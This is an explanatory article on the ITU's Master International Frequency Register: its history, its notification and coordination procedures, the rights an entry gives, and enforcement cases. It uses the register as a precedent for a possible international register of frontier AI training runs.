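# The ITU's Master International Frequency Register as a precedent for registering AI systems

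## The radio register and the question it raises for AI

The Master International Frequency Register (the Master Register) is a database in which governments record the radio frequencies that their transmitters and satellites use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, keeps it in Geneva. Its basic unit is the frequency assignment, a state's authorisation for a radio station to use a given frequency under stated conditions. ITU's *Guardians of the airwaves* reported in November 2025 that the register held over 3.1 million assignments for terrestrial services (stations on the ground, at sea and in the air) and 4.1 million for space services. An overview that ITU wrote some time after its 2019 conference gave 2.6 million terrestrial assignments and 1.1 million in space. Space assignments have therefore grown much faster, although the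 two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of entry.

States register their frequency assignments because a properly recorded assignment has international recognition, which means other states must take it into account when they assign frequencies to their own stations. States have declared radio stations to a common office since 1906, so the Master Register is a natural precedent to study when asking whether they could also declare their most powerful AI systems to an international body.

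### Why radio needs a common list

A radio receiver picks out one frequency and turns whatever arrives on it into sound, pictures or data. If two transmitters use the same frequency at the same time, their signals add together at the antenna, and an ordinary receiver cannot separate them unless one is much stronger. Over open ground, the power that reaches an antenna falls roughly with the square of the distance. If a listener near a border is 40 km from the home station and 80 km from a foreign station of equal power, the foreign signal arrives with a quarter of the power of the wanted one, which is easily enough to spoil a broadcast. Countries can reuse each other's frequencies because hills and the curve of the earth usually weaken distant signals much more than this.

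Radio waves below about 30 MHz can travel much further, because they can bounce off the upper atmosphere and come down on another continent. For a long time, according to ITU's account of frequency management, this part of the spectrum carried all long-distance radio. Satellite signals also cross borders, since one beam can cover dozens of countries. A government may therefore carefully license every transmitter on its territory and still lose its broadcasts or air-traffic control to interference from a station abroad over which it has no authority. The treaty term for the serious cases is harmful interference, meaning interference that endangers a safety service or seriously degrades or interrupts a radio service operating under the rules.

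An administration that knows what its neighbours use can avoid interference by choosing another frequency, lowering the power or turning the antenna before anyone builds the station. According to ITU's *Notification of Frequency Assignments for Recording in the Master Register* (2016), a seminar paper for national regulators, a state therefore has to declare every assignment that could disturb a foreign station or pick up interference from one, whether the foreign stations are "existing or future". Including future stations matters because later planners abroad have no reason to steer clear of an assignment that was never declared.

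### The ITU and its parts

The ITU has 194 member states, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026). Its highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to elect the union's leaders and set its budget and strategy. The conference last met in Doha in November 2026.

The rules on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits are in a separate binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, which runs to more than 2,300 pages. Member states revise it about every four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. The 2019 conference, in Sharm el-Sheikh, drew some 3,400 delegates from 163 states. The 2027 conference will meet in Shanghai in the autumn.

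A state deals with ITU through its administration, the government department or regulator it has assigned to the task. A television company or satellite operator cannot file for itself. The administration files, acquires the rights and duties that come with the entry, and passes them on to the operator through a national licence. A government is therefore responsible for any interference a private transmitter causes in a neighbouring country.

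The Radiocommunication Bureau ("the Bureau") receives the administrations' notices, examines them and keeps the Master Register. Every two weeks it publishes a circular with the details of new and proposed assignments, so that any state can see what the others are doing. ITU's *Information Note* to circular 3077 counts 3,846 notices for terrestrial stations that the Bureau acknowledged in a single issue. In ITU's *Report to the Thirty-Third Meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026), the Bureau's director wrote that requests to coordinate satellite networks were taking 14 months to process, though the rules allow only 4, while a freeze on recruitment left posts empty.

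The Radio Regulations Board ("the Board") is above the Bureau on questions of interpretation and dispute. The Plenipotentiary Conference elects its twelve members from five regions of the world, and they serve part-time and independently of their governments. They approve the rules for applying the Radio Regulations, hear appeals against the Bureau's decisions and investigate harmful interference that the states concerned have failed to settle. The Board elected in Doha for 2027 to 2030 has members from both the United States and China, according to Business News This Week (2026). A state that loses before the Board can take the matter to the other states at the next World Radiocommunication Conference. In interference cases the Board makes recommendations, and a solution then depends largely on the cooperation of the administrations involved.

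### From a list of stations to a register

The earliest ancestor of the Master Register was a list of stations. Thirty states signed the first International Radiotelegraph Convention in Berlin on 3 November 1906, chiefly to settle how ships and coast stations should exchange messages. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* mentions a list of radiotelegraph stations among the results. The bureau of the existing telegraph union handled the paperwork. This led to countries declaring frequencies, at first very loosely. Until 1927, according to ITU's *Keeping interference in check*, a country could take almost any frequency it liked and simply notify the union, which published it in its International Frequency List.

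A conference in Washington in 1927 drew up the first table allocating frequency bands to different kinds of service. By the late 1940s, new services had nevertheless packed the usable spectrum so tightly that broadcasts came through garbled, and radio experts feared that civil aircraft could no longer fly safely because they could not rely on contact with the ground. States could see from the list which frequencies others were using, but nobody had the job of objecting.

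The International Radio Conference at Atlantic City in 1947 created that job by setting up the International Frequency Registration Board. The board had eleven technically trained members, whom ITU's *International Frequency Registration Board (IFRB), 1947-1993* describes as "custodians of an international public trust" with no mandate to represent their own countries. (ITU's 2025 article dates the board to 1959, but ITU's own conference records show that it was created in 1947.) Under the scheme in ITU's *International Radio Conference (Atlantic City, 1947)*, the members would keep a master list, inform all states of each new registration so that they could object, and complete the registration only if they found that it conformed to the Radio Regulations.

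Putting this into effect took years and split the membership. The United Nations' *Implementation of the Decisions of the Atlantic City Telecommunication Conferences of 1947* (1952) describes the dispute. Seventy-six states met in Geneva in the second half of 1951 to adopt new frequency lists, with room for some 80,000 assignments, and sixty-three of them signed the resulting agreement. It ended the old Berne list after 29 February 1952 and let the new body begin registration the next day. The delegations of the Soviet Union, the Byelorussian and Ukrainian republics, and six allied states of eastern Europe rejected it outright. They complained that the new plans disregarded frequencies already in use, and that about 400 assignments in Asia to countries on the Soviet border were the same as Soviet frequencies or close to them. They also denied that the new body could lawfully do what the agreement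 required, and declared that they would keep to the Berne list, which gave priority to whoever had notified a frequency first.

So the modern register began with part of the world outside it. The dispute was about how much weight past use should carry and whether an international body may judge what a state has declared. There is no reason to think a register of AI systems would avoid either question.

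The present institutions date from a 1992 reform. A committee reviewing ITU's structure had proposed separating the registration board's high-level regulatory work from the everyday administration in its secretariat. The member states therefore replaced the full-time board with the part-time Radio Regulations Board, whose elected members took up their duties on 1 January 1995, and gave the Master Register to the new Bureau. Since then the Bureau has examined the entries, and the Board has heard complaints.

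### What there would be to declare in AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, usually called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer starts with more or less random weights and uses a program to adjust them step by step on an enormous quantity of text, images or other data until the outputs improve. A training run is the computation that produces a model in this way or substantially changes an existing one.

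The amount of computation, or compute, serves as a rough measure of the size of a run. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary calculation such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose that a developer uses 10,000 specialised chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the run comes to

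10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Legislators can attach duties to such a figure by setting a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. Laws often use these thresholds to pick out frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time. The fit is imperfect because a model can stop being frontier within a year or two, while the threshold stays the same until someone amends the law.

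A deployed model is one in actual use, whether on a public website, in a company's product, or on a government department's own machines. It is less clear whether use by the developer's own staff before release counts as deployment, and a register would have to settle this. Training runs and deployed models do not correspond one to one. A run may fail and produce nothing worth using, or it may produce a base model from which the developer or other firms derive many versions. A run also happens in a certain place between certain dates, while copies of a deployed model can operate in data centres in many countries at once. In this respect the training run is more like a frequency assignment, which also belongs to a station in a known place.

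Could AI developers, or their governments, declare such things to an international body as states declare frequencies? Under the radio model, each developer would report to its own government, which would file an entry that every other government could read. Developers might instead file directly, which would be quicker but would leave no state answerable for the contents. The idea is an extrapolation from radio and does not come from ITU. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) does not list registration among the AI priorities agreed at the Doha conference, which it gives as secure and interoperable use, international standards and best practices, and help for developing countries in building skills.

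### Three things a register can do

Unlike two transmitters on one frequency, two training runs in different countries do not interfere with each other. How much this difference weakens the comparison depends on what the register is for, since registers serve quite different purposes.

The Master Register mainly protects those who declare, much as a land register lets an owner record a title so that nobody else can sell the plot. APT's *Registration of Frequency Assignments in the ITU Master International Frequency Register (MIFR)* (2025), a report that South Asian regulators adopted through the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, names four purposes: fair and efficient access to the spectrum, international recognition, the prevention of harmful interference, and the preservation of rights for future use. All four concern a state's share of the spectrum or its security in that share. Because declarers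 want their entries, the typical abuse is to declare too much, including satellites that the filer may never launch.

A register can also identify who is responsible for something. A number plate, for example, lets a stranger find out who is responsible for a car, though it gives the driver no right to the road. Similarly, ITU's Bureau publishes a list of ship and coast stations, which the union's overview describes as a key element in safety of life at sea. A rescue service that picks up a call needs to know which vessel is calling. An AI register of this kind would link each deployed model to a developer and a state, so that a government whose banks or hospitals were attacked by an AI system would know whom to contact. This would work only if investigators could tell which model did the damage.

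Finally, a register can give a supervisor claims to check against other evidence, as a tax return does. The radio precedent is weaker here. The Bureau regularly reviews whether the Master Register agrees with actual use, and the registration board of 1947 already had the duty of amending or eliminating entries that did not. These checks serve other users, who may be waiting for a frequency that an unused entry blocks. They do not cover whether a transmitter's owner is doing something dangerous, which is mostly what a supervisor of frontier AI would want to find out. An AI entry for that purpose would list, say, the compute, place and dates of a training run, and an inspector would try to confirm them.

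The declarer's interest is then the reverse of what it is in radio. A developer or state gains nothing directly from an entry that exists to help others check on it, and may lose secrecy or freedom of action, so the likely abuse is to leave things out. The Master Register's entries serve several purposes, but states file them for protection, and any contribution to identification or supervision is a by-product. An AI register meant mainly for identification or supervision would need another reason for states to file.

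## How a frequency assignment is notified and recorded

To enter an assignment in the Master Register, an administration sends the Bureau a formal notice describing the station. This step, called notification, may be the whole procedure for a transmitter on the ground. The notice for a satellite network usually comes years after the first filing, because the state must first settle questions of interference with the holders of earlier filings, a negotiation called coordination.

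Article 9 of the Radio Regulations governs coordination, and Article 11 governs notification and recording. States amended both at the 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference in Dubai, and the new edition entered into force on 1 January 2025 (ITU, 2024). The Dutch government's database of laws has the consolidated English text under the Dutch title *Radioreglement 1979* (ITU, 2023). Each paragraph has its own number, so "No. 11.31" is a single provision of Article 11.

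### What a state has to declare

A state must notify any assignment that could interfere with a foreign station, will be used for international radio traffic, needs coordination, or belongs to a world or regional frequency plan with no notification procedure of its own. It must also notify an assignment if it wants international recognition for it, or if the station departs from the Regulations and the state wants it recorded for information. A weak transmitter deep inside a large country may meet none of these conditions, in which case the government does not have to notify it.

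Similar conditions apply to stations that only receive signals from satellites, since a receiver can experience interference without causing any. A government may choose to enter the frequencies on which its radio observatories receive natural signals from space. Changes to a recorded assignment go through the same procedure as a new assignment.

Nos. 11.13 and 11.14 exclude some stations from notification, including ships, other mobile stations and radio amateurs. They also exclude short-wave broadcasters between 5,900 and 26,100 kHz, which follow a separate procedure in Article 12. States also do not notify frequencies that the Regulations reserve for common use by all ground stations of a given service; the Bureau enters those itself.

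Not every transmitter needs its own notice. A state may describe one typical station and the area in which others like it will operate. But broadcasting stations always need individual notices, as do ground stations close enough to a satellite earth station (a station on the ground that communicates with satellites) for the two to interfere with each other.

### Coordination before the notice

Most geostationary satellites have to go through coordination because they all share one ring, about 36,000 km above the equator. A dish on the ground separates neighbouring satellites by their direction, so two that are close together and use the same frequencies can interfere with each other. Under No. 9.7, a state must coordinate a new geostationary network with the others on the ring, unless the band falls under a plan in which states have already shared out the frequencies. For satellites in other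 orbits, the duty applies mainly where it is imposed by a footnote to the Table of Frequency Allocations in Article 5, which lists the services that may use each band.

The state sends its request for coordination to the Bureau with the technical data. The Bureau checks that the proposed use conforms to the Table and works out which administrations the network may affect. It then publishes the request, with their names, in its fortnightly International Frequency Information Circular. It has four months to do this.

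Other administrations have four months from the date of publication to respond. An administration missing from the list can ask the Bureau to add it, giving technical reasons, and the filing state can ask the Bureau to remove one. Each administration on the list must study the likely interference and either agree or object. An administration that objects must identify the assignments it is concerned about and, if it can, suggest a solution.

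A state cannot block a network by failing to answer. When both networks are geostationary, the filing state can ask the Bureau for help once the four months for replying are over. The Bureau then asks the other state for a decision, waits 30 days, sends a reminder and waits another 15. If that state still has not answered, it is treated as having promised not to complain of harmful interference from the new network and not to cause any to it. For most other satellite networks that need coordination, a state is treated this way as soon as the four months pass without an answer.

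This could be difficult for a small administration with few engineers, and the Regulations make some allowance for it. If a planned satellite might interfere with stations on the ground, an administration that needs help can ask the Bureau to do the calculation. The request counts as an objection until the result arrives.

If there is an objection, the two sides exchange data and meet, and often one of them changes a beam or a power level. The Bureau publishes the changes. If the two sides cannot agree on how much interference is acceptable, either may ask the Bureau for its own assessment, which is not binding. If they still disagree, the filing state can still send a notice, but it must wait until six months after its request was published.

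Some satellite networks, chiefly those in non-geostationary orbits, need no coordination and follow a simpler procedure called advance publication. The state sends the Bureau a general description no more than seven years, and preferably at least two years, before the planned first use. The Bureau publishes the description within two months, and other administrations then have four months to comment. If a difficulty arises, the state must first look for a solution that requires no change to other administrations' networks. It may submit its notice with the description, but the Bureau then treats the notice as received no earlier than four months after publication. Under No. 9.5A, the main purpose of this procedure is to inform all administrations of developments in space radio.

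### The notice and its date of receipt

Appendix 4 of the Radio Regulations lists the data that a request or notice must contain. The revised version takes up nearly eighty pages of ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conference 2023 (WRC-23) Final Acts* (2024). The data include the station's position or orbit, its frequencies, power and antennas, the area it serves and the date of first use. An engineer in another country can use these data to estimate how strong the new signals will be there.

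Some filings must also include a promise. In the Americas, for example, television satellites receive their programmes from the ground in the band from 17.3 to 17.7 GHz, and other satellites may transmit towards the earth in the same band. A state that files for one of these other satellites must include an "enforceable commitment" to act immediately on any report of harmful interference to the television satellites.

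If a notice lacks a mandatory item and the state cannot supply it at once, the Bureau returns the notice with comments. It marks a complete notice with its date of receipt and examines notices in order of those dates. Within two months it must publish the contents and the date in the circular, which also serves as the acknowledgement of receipt. According to APT, these notices appear in Part I of the circular, where the state can check that the Bureau has reproduced its data correctly.

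The Bureau may not act on a notice that has a technical bearing on one it received earlier until it has reached a finding on the earlier notice. It may postpone a finding only if it lacks the data to reach one. No. 7.5A gives no priority to a station that operates before its administration has begun the procedure, so a state cannot gain priority by switching on its transmitter first.

The Bureau also refuses notices that come too early. For a satellite network, it accepts them from three years before first use, presumably to keep states from recording stations that are still a distant plan. The satellite must also be in use within seven years of the day the Bureau receives the complete request for coordination. In the 2015 edition of Article 11, ITU's *Notification and recording of frequency assignments*, the seven years ran instead from the receipt of information under No. 9.1A. *Tractatenblad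 van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2024), the Dutch treaty series, shows that the 2023 conference deleted that provision.

### An invented network and its dates

Suppose a state files for one geostationary satellite that will provide internet access. The ground stations will transmit to it between 29.5 and 30 GHz, and it will transmit back between 19.7 and 20.2 GHz. The Bureau receives the complete request for coordination on 1 March 2027, and the operator plans to start service on 1 March 2033.

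| Date | Step | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Bureau receives the request and the seven years begin | Nos. 9.30 and 11.44 |
| 1 July 2027 | Last day for the Bureau to publish the request | No. 9.38 |
| 1 November 2027 | Last day for other administrations to agree or object, if the Bureau published on 1 July | Nos. 9.51 and 9.52 |
| 1 March 2030 | First day on which the Bureau accepts the notice | No. 11.25 |
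| 1 May 2030 | Last day for the Bureau to publish a notice that arrived on 1 March | No. 11.28 |
| 1 March 2033 | Planned first use | |
| 1 March 2034 | Last date for first use | No. 11.44 |

The Bureau is unlikely to meet the date in the second line of the table. If publication takes the 14 months that the Bureau's director reported in 2026, it would slip to about 1 May 2028, and the deadline for objections would slip to 1 September 2028. The date of 1 March 2034 would not change, so the filer would have less time. The state would have 18 months instead of 28 to negotiate between the last objection and the first possible notice.

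It can keep negotiating after March 2030, since it does not have to send the notice on the first possible day. The plan also leaves a year between the intended start of service and the last date. A launch failure would probably cause a longer delay than that, because a replacement satellite usually takes more than a year to build.

Changes to the request can start a new seven-year period. If the state adds another frequency band on 1 March 2029, the new band has until 1 March 2036, while the original bands keep their 2034 deadline. Moving the satellite to another position on the geostationary ring also gives the request a new date of receipt. The 2023 conference wrote these rules into No. 9.30.

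### The three examinations

The Bureau first examines, under No. 11.31, whether the assignment conforms with the Table of Frequency Allocations and with certain other provisions of the Regulations. The Bureau's Rules of Procedure, which the Board approves, list those other provisions. The invented network should pass because the Table allocates both of its bands to this kind of satellite service worldwide. It would fail if its ground stations transmitted at 17.5 GHz, because No. 5.516 allows geostationary satellites to receive at that frequency only on links that feed broadcasting satellites. The Bureau would have found the fault in 2027, because it applies the same test to the request for coordination.

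The network could pass in 2027 and still fail in 2030. Under No. 7.4A, the Bureau normally tests the request against the rules in force when it receives the complete request, and tests the notice for conformity with the Table under the rules in force when it receives the complete notice. If states meeting in Shanghai between those dates change the allocation of one of the two bands, and the change is in force by March 2030, the network has to satisfy the new allocation.

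In the second examination, under No. 11.32, the Bureau checks whether the state has completed the coordination procedure with the administrations concerned. It generally applies the requirements that were in force when it received the coordination request, so a state does not usually have to reopen negotiations because the rules have changed. However, the Bureau ignores any requirement that a conference has since abolished and applies any entirely new form of coordination that a conference has since introduced.

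The Bureau carries out the third examination, under No. 11.32A, only if the state declares that it could not complete coordination with another administration. It then calculates the probability of harmful interference between the new network and that administration's assignments. Conferences have laid down a special method for satellites more than 7 degrees apart in some bands near 6 GHz, and more than 6 degrees apart in some bands between about 11 and 14 GHz. Both separations are over 4,000 km along the geostationary orbit. For other cases, including the invented network, the method comes from the Rules of Procedure.

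The calculation covers assignments already in the Master Register and networks whose requests the Bureau has published but whose states have not yet sent a notice. The Bureau considers these networks in the order it published their requests. A network that still exists only as a filing can therefore lead to an unfavourable finding against a satellite ready for launch.

The examinations vary in some cases. No. 11.33 provides for a similar calculation between earth stations and other stations on the ground, and No. 11.34 for a comparison with any frequency plan that covers the band. For radio observatories, the Bureau carries out only the first examination.

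### Recorded, returned or recorded anyway

Suppose the Bureau named eight administrations when it published the invented network's request, and the state has reached agreement with six of them by March 2030. If the state had all eight agreements and a favourable finding in the first examination, the Bureau would record the assignments in the Master Register and list the eight administrations in the entry. If an agreement is for a limited period, the entry is valid only for that period.

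If two administrations have not given their agreement, the Bureau returns the notice unless the notifying state declares that it could not complete coordination. In that case, the Bureau calculates the interference between the new network and those two administrations' assignments. If the result is favourable for both, the Bureau records the network, and the entry shows which administrations have agreed and which have a favourable finding without having agreed. If the result is unfavourable for either, the Bureau returns the notice and indicates what the state should do next.

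Under No. 11.41, the state can then resubmit the notice and ask for reconsideration, and the Bureau must enter the assignment, with the name of the administration whose assignments led to the unfavourable finding. The state must tell the Bureau that it has tried and failed to reach agreement. It must also immediately stop any harmful interference that the new network causes to those assignments. If the Bureau cannot do the calculation, the state may proceed as if the finding had been unfavourable.

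If the two states later reach agreement, the Bureau removes the remark from the entry. It also reviews the finding if the other state's conflicting assignments are not in use by their own deadline. A state may therefore insist on an entry in the hope that the other never launches.

If a notice fails the first examination, insisting does not help. The Bureau then records the assignment only for information, and only if the state undertakes to operate it under No. 4.4, which allows use outside the rules if the station causes no harmful interference and claims no protection. Otherwise the Bureau returns the notice. An entry for information gives the state no right to recognition, but a state might accept one to let others know that the station exists.

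A state has six months to resubmit a returned notice without it counting as a new one. If the Bureau returned the invented network's notice on 1 October 2030, it would have to receive it again by 1 April 2031. If it received the notice later, the notice would get a new date of receipt. If that date fell after 1 March 2034, the Bureau would send the notice back, and the state would have to start again with a new request for coordination.

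According to APT, the circular lists favourable findings in Part II and unfavourable ones in Part III. In the invented case, even a favourable finding would lead only to a provisional entry, because the notice arrived before the satellite was in use. The entry stays provisional until the state confirms use, and the Bureau cancels it if the state misses the deadline.

### The shorter path for a station on the ground

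Suppose the same state also wants to run a radio link between two masts from 1 September 2027. In most bands it can submit the notice without first requesting coordination. The Bureau accepts the notice from 1 June 2027, three months before first use. (For platforms that carry radio equipment at altitudes of 20 to 50 km, it accepts notices from three or five years before first use, depending on the service.)

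An administration submits its notices in a text file, which can hold any number of them. APT describes a header that identifies the administration, followed by the notices and a final section with their total number. The administration checks that the data are in the required form with ITU's online validation tool, then submits the file through a secure website. If the masts are not ready on 1 September 2027, the state can ask for an extension of up to six months, to 1 March 2028. If it does not, it risks losing the entry.

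For this link the Bureau will usually carry out only the first examination, because the calculations under Nos. 11.32A and 11.33 always involve at least one satellite or earth station. Outside the frequency plans, the Bureau does not calculate whether two countries' terrestrial stations would interfere with each other. Neighbouring countries settle that themselves, often through agreements about border areas, and negotiating is easier with a state that has declared its stations.

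In some bands, a state has to take extra steps before it can notify an assignment. If a plan covers the frequency, the state checks that the plan lists the assignment with the same technical characteristics, and if it doesn't, the state has to ask for a change to the plan. In other bands, a footnote to the Table requires the state to seek its neighbours' agreement under No. 9.21. Brazil and Mexico, for example, need to do this before they use the band from 6,425 to 7,125 MHz for mobile telephone networks, according to the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken.

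A station can still be recorded in the register if a neighbouring country refuses its agreement. A footnote in the 2015 edition of the ITU's Radio Regulations provides for a favourable finding in that case, but the station must not cause harmful interference to the objecting country's service or claim protection from it. The 2023 conference did not change the footnote.

A satellite earth station's coordination area is the zone around it in which interference is possible. If this area reaches into another country, the state planning the station writes directly to that country instead of going through the Bureau. The neighbour has 30 days to acknowledge the letter and four months to agree or object. If it does not acknowledge the letter, it receives reminders, two of them from the Bureau. If it still has not replied after about 90 days in all, it is treated as having accepted the interference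 and made the same two promises as in the satellite case.

### What the Bureau does not examine

The Bureau carries out the examinations listed in Nos. 11.30 to 11.34 using the data that the state has filed, and none of them involves inspecting the station. For a satellite, it does this before the satellite is in orbit. The examination would not show that a state had filed a lower power than it meant to use.

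The Bureau can reasonably accept declarations as filed because a false entry in the Master Register tends to come to light. A transmitter that is stronger than its entry interferes with someone else's reception, and the affected party can compare the signal it receives with what the other state declared. An AI register that copied this procedure would lack that check, because nobody abroad would notice any interference if a developer understated the size of a training run. This argument is an inference from the radio rules, not a point that ITU makes.

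The Bureau also does not judge whether a service is desirable. It does not consider whether a country needs another television satellite or whether the operator can pay for one. The preamble of the Regulations commits states to use no more frequencies than they need for a satisfactory service, but the Bureau does not compare filings with a state's needs. States made the judgements about merit together when they decided in the Table which services may use which bands, and the Bureau only checks whether a notice fits. States have no comparable table for AI that would settle which kinds of training run are acceptable. Until they agree on one, the office in charge of an AI register could date and publish declarations as the Bureau does, but it would have nothing to examine them against.

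The procedure also does not cover territorial disputes. Under No. 0.11, ITU expresses no opinion on the sovereignty or legal status of any country or territory when it applies the Regulations, so a recorded station on disputed land is not evidence of who owns the land.

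## What an entry gives its holder

An entry in the Master Register gives a state a claim on how other states assign their own frequencies. Under Article 8 of the Radio Regulations, states derive their rights and duties regarding each other's frequencies from the Master Register or, in some bands, from a plan in which they shared out the frequencies beforehand. The 2023 conference did not revise Article 8, according to its Final Acts (ITU, 2024).

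### International recognition

No. 8.3 grants international recognition to every assignment that the Bureau has recorded with a favourable finding in its first examination, under No. 11.31. According to ITU, this means other administrations must take the assignment into account when making their own, to avoid harmful interference. A regulator who wants to license a new transmitter therefore has to find out what foreign states have recorded on that frequency. *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration* (Allison, 2023) describes checking the Master Register as the first step.

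Other states can still use the same frequency wherever this causes no harmful interference, and they do not need the holder's consent unless the Regulations require coordination. A faint disturbance that spoils nobody's reception does not breach the duty. Recognition also gives no right to do business abroad, so a satellite operator still needs a licence from each country in which its customers transmit.

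Under No. 8.5, if a station whose assignment does not conform with No. 11.31 causes harmful interference to a properly recorded one, its administration must end the interference immediately. Suppose a state opens a television transmitter in a band that the Table of Frequency Allocations reserves for aircraft, and pilots in the next country can no longer hear their controllers. The first state must end the interference even if its transmitter was there earlier or would be expensive to move.

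When both stations conform, No. 8.5 does not decide between them. No. 8.3 refers to the procedure for the band, so the outcome depends on what the two states agreed in coordination or on a frequency plan. Allison describes recognition as critical for spacecraft, which have to work for many years at great distances. An operator cannot send a technician to refit a satellite for another frequency, as it could with a transmitter on the ground.

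### Strong and weak entries

The strongest entry has a favourable finding in every examination and the agreement of every administration the state had to coordinate with. Its holder has international recognition, and those administrations have accepted the new signals on known terms.

An entry that the Bureau made at the state's insistence is weaker only towards the administration it names, because No. 11.42 obliges the holder to give way to that administration if harmful interference occurs. Towards everyone else the entry appears to have the usual standing, since No. 8.3 depends only on the first examination, which it passed. Such an entry can be worth having, because the Bureau calculates only a probability of interference, and the actual interference may be slight or the other satellite may be near the end of its life. The operator still risks having to switch off part of its satellite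 after customers have signed contracts.

Stations with favourable findings can still have different rights in the same band. Matas and Henri explain in *ITU Radio Regulatory Framework for Small Satellite Design and Operation* that the Table divides services into primary and secondary. A station in a secondary service may not cause harmful interference to a primary service in the same band, and it cannot claim protection from interference caused by one. If two stations in neighbouring countries both have conforming entries, one may therefore still have to give way to the other.

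The weakest entry is one for information only, whose holder has accepted the conditions of No. 4.4 and can claim no protection.

The Board added a new group of such entries in 2026. The Table does not allocate any frequency between 275 and 3,000 GHz to a service, although two footnotes identify parts of that range for certain uses. Under a rule in ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the record of the Board's meeting from 29 June to 3 July, the Bureau gives assignments in this range an unfavourable finding even if they match one of the footnotes. It records those that match with the letter U, which marks an entry for information only. A research group that experiments at 300 GHz can make its work known this way but cannot keep others off the frequency.

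### What an earlier date is worth

Most satellite bands are open to whoever files first. In these bands, according to Matas and Henri, a state planning a new network has to coordinate with the holders of earlier assignments. These include assignments already in the Master Register with a favourable finding, networks that have completed coordination, and networks that have only begun it. A network that has only begun coordination counts from the day the Bureau received its data. Ground stations in the same band count if they operate under the rules or will do so within three years of the publication of the new network's request.

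In the earlier invented example, the first state's request for coordination reaches the Bureau on 1 March 2027. In March 2029 a second state requests coordination for a satellite two degrees away on the same frequencies. It must seek the first state's agreement, even though the first satellite may exist only as drawings. If the talks fail, the second state might obtain an entry on insistence and launch in 2031. Its satellite interferes with nobody for two years because the neighbouring position is empty. When the first satellite enters service on 1 March 2033, the second state must immediately stop any harmful interference to it, even though the second state's satellite was in orbit first. If the first state instead misses its deadline of 1 March 2034, it loses its entry and the second state is free of the restriction.

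An earlier date puts the burden of adapting on the newcomer, but it does not give the earlier filer a veto. Matas and Henri describe coordination as a formal obligation on both sides, and an earlier filer that does not answer usually loses its right to complain.

The Board departed from that rule for Iran in 2026. According to the July decisions, the Bureau had since 28 February recorded an objection on Iran's behalf whenever a new filing might affect Iranian assignments. Iran had evidently stopped replying, and it complained to the Board that year that the United States and Israel had damaged its telecommunications. By the summer Iran was sending comments again, and the Board told the Bureau to end the arrangement once Iran confirmed that it was no longer needed. A state can thus keep the benefit of its earlier filings during a crisis, but in this case that required a decision by the Board.

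Priority is also not ownership. The ITU Constitution treats frequencies and orbits as limited natural resources to which all countries should have equitable access. Allison points out that the protected status is not permanent, and that a permanent grant would conflict with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from appropriating outer space. The holder must keep operating the station as notified, and can lose the entry after a long interruption. In practice, an operator that replaces each ageing satellite in time can hold the same position for decades, which may look much like property to a latecomer.

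### Shares that nobody has to file for first

States with a space industry can file early, which puts other states at a disadvantage. In some bands, states have therefore agreed on plans that set frequencies aside. A country's share, called an allotment, is a channel listed in the plan for use in a named country or area. According to Matas and Henri, a satellite plan gives each country a predetermined position in orbit and the free use, at any time, of a certain amount of spectrum there. Even a country that has never built a satellite holds this share, without having to file first.

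The space plans cover only some of the frequencies for television satellites and for links with fixed ground stations. The drawback of reserving shares is that some may go unused for decades. Matas and Henri call efficiency and equity two major requirements that are "not always compatible".

A similar question would arise for AI if an international register gave an advantage to those who declared first. The states with the largest developers would get most of that advantage. The ITU has tried to remedy this problem in radio by reserving a share for latecomers. Applying this to AI is an extrapolation that assumes an AI register would have something scarce to distribute.

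A plan settles who is entitled to which frequencies, but states still have to follow it. Italy is the best-known offender in Europe. Its FM stations have long interfered with those of its neighbours, which rely on the regional plan GE84. At the Board's meeting in summer 2026, Italy asked for a more balanced distribution of frequencies that would allow a reasonable number of additional Italian stations. The Board replied that Italy's difficulties came from its own decision not to follow the agreement, and urged it to close every station it had not coordinated. The Board had made similar appeals before. Switzerland plans to resume FM broadcasting in 2027, which could revive old cases of interference.

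### When another state does not comply

The holder of an entry has to detect harmful interference on its own. Matas and Henri advise administrations to monitor the bands for irregularities in other countries' transmissions, and to check that their own stations still match what they notified. A state that finds harmful interference reports it to the administration responsible for the source, using the format in Appendix 10 to the Radio Regulations. That administration should investigate and stop the interference.

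If that fails, the state can turn to the Bureau, which under Article 13 studies cases of interference and alleged breaches of the Regulations and makes recommendations. The next stage is the Board, which can find that a state has not complied, call on it to act, and have the Bureau publish the case on a dedicated web page.

Under No. 13.6, the Bureau can also cancel an entry if reliable information suggests that an assignment is not in use or that the station operates differently from what the state notified. It first asks the administration for an explanation, and may cancel the entry if the answer is unsatisfactory or does not come. According to Allison, the Board has to review any such cancellation, and the state can appeal to a conference. The procedure does not provide for fines or compensation. The ITU Constitution also leaves states their freedom over military radio installations.

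The procedure works best when both governments want to end the interference. The United Kingdom had reported interference on 15,295 kHz, a short-wave frequency used by the BBC. China then monitored the frequency and told the Board that it had observed only the BBC's English programme. The United Kingdom had checked every day since 26 March 2026 and found no interference either. The Board thanked both governments in July and did not have to establish where the earlier interference had come from.

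### Interference with European satellites

A typical television satellite receives a signal from the ground, shifts it to another frequency and sends it back down over a wide area. It repeats whatever reaches it in the right band, so someone with a large dish can aim a stronger signal at it and spoil or replace a channel for viewers in many countries. Operators can often find the source's approximate location by comparing how the unwanted signal arrives through two neighbouring satellites.

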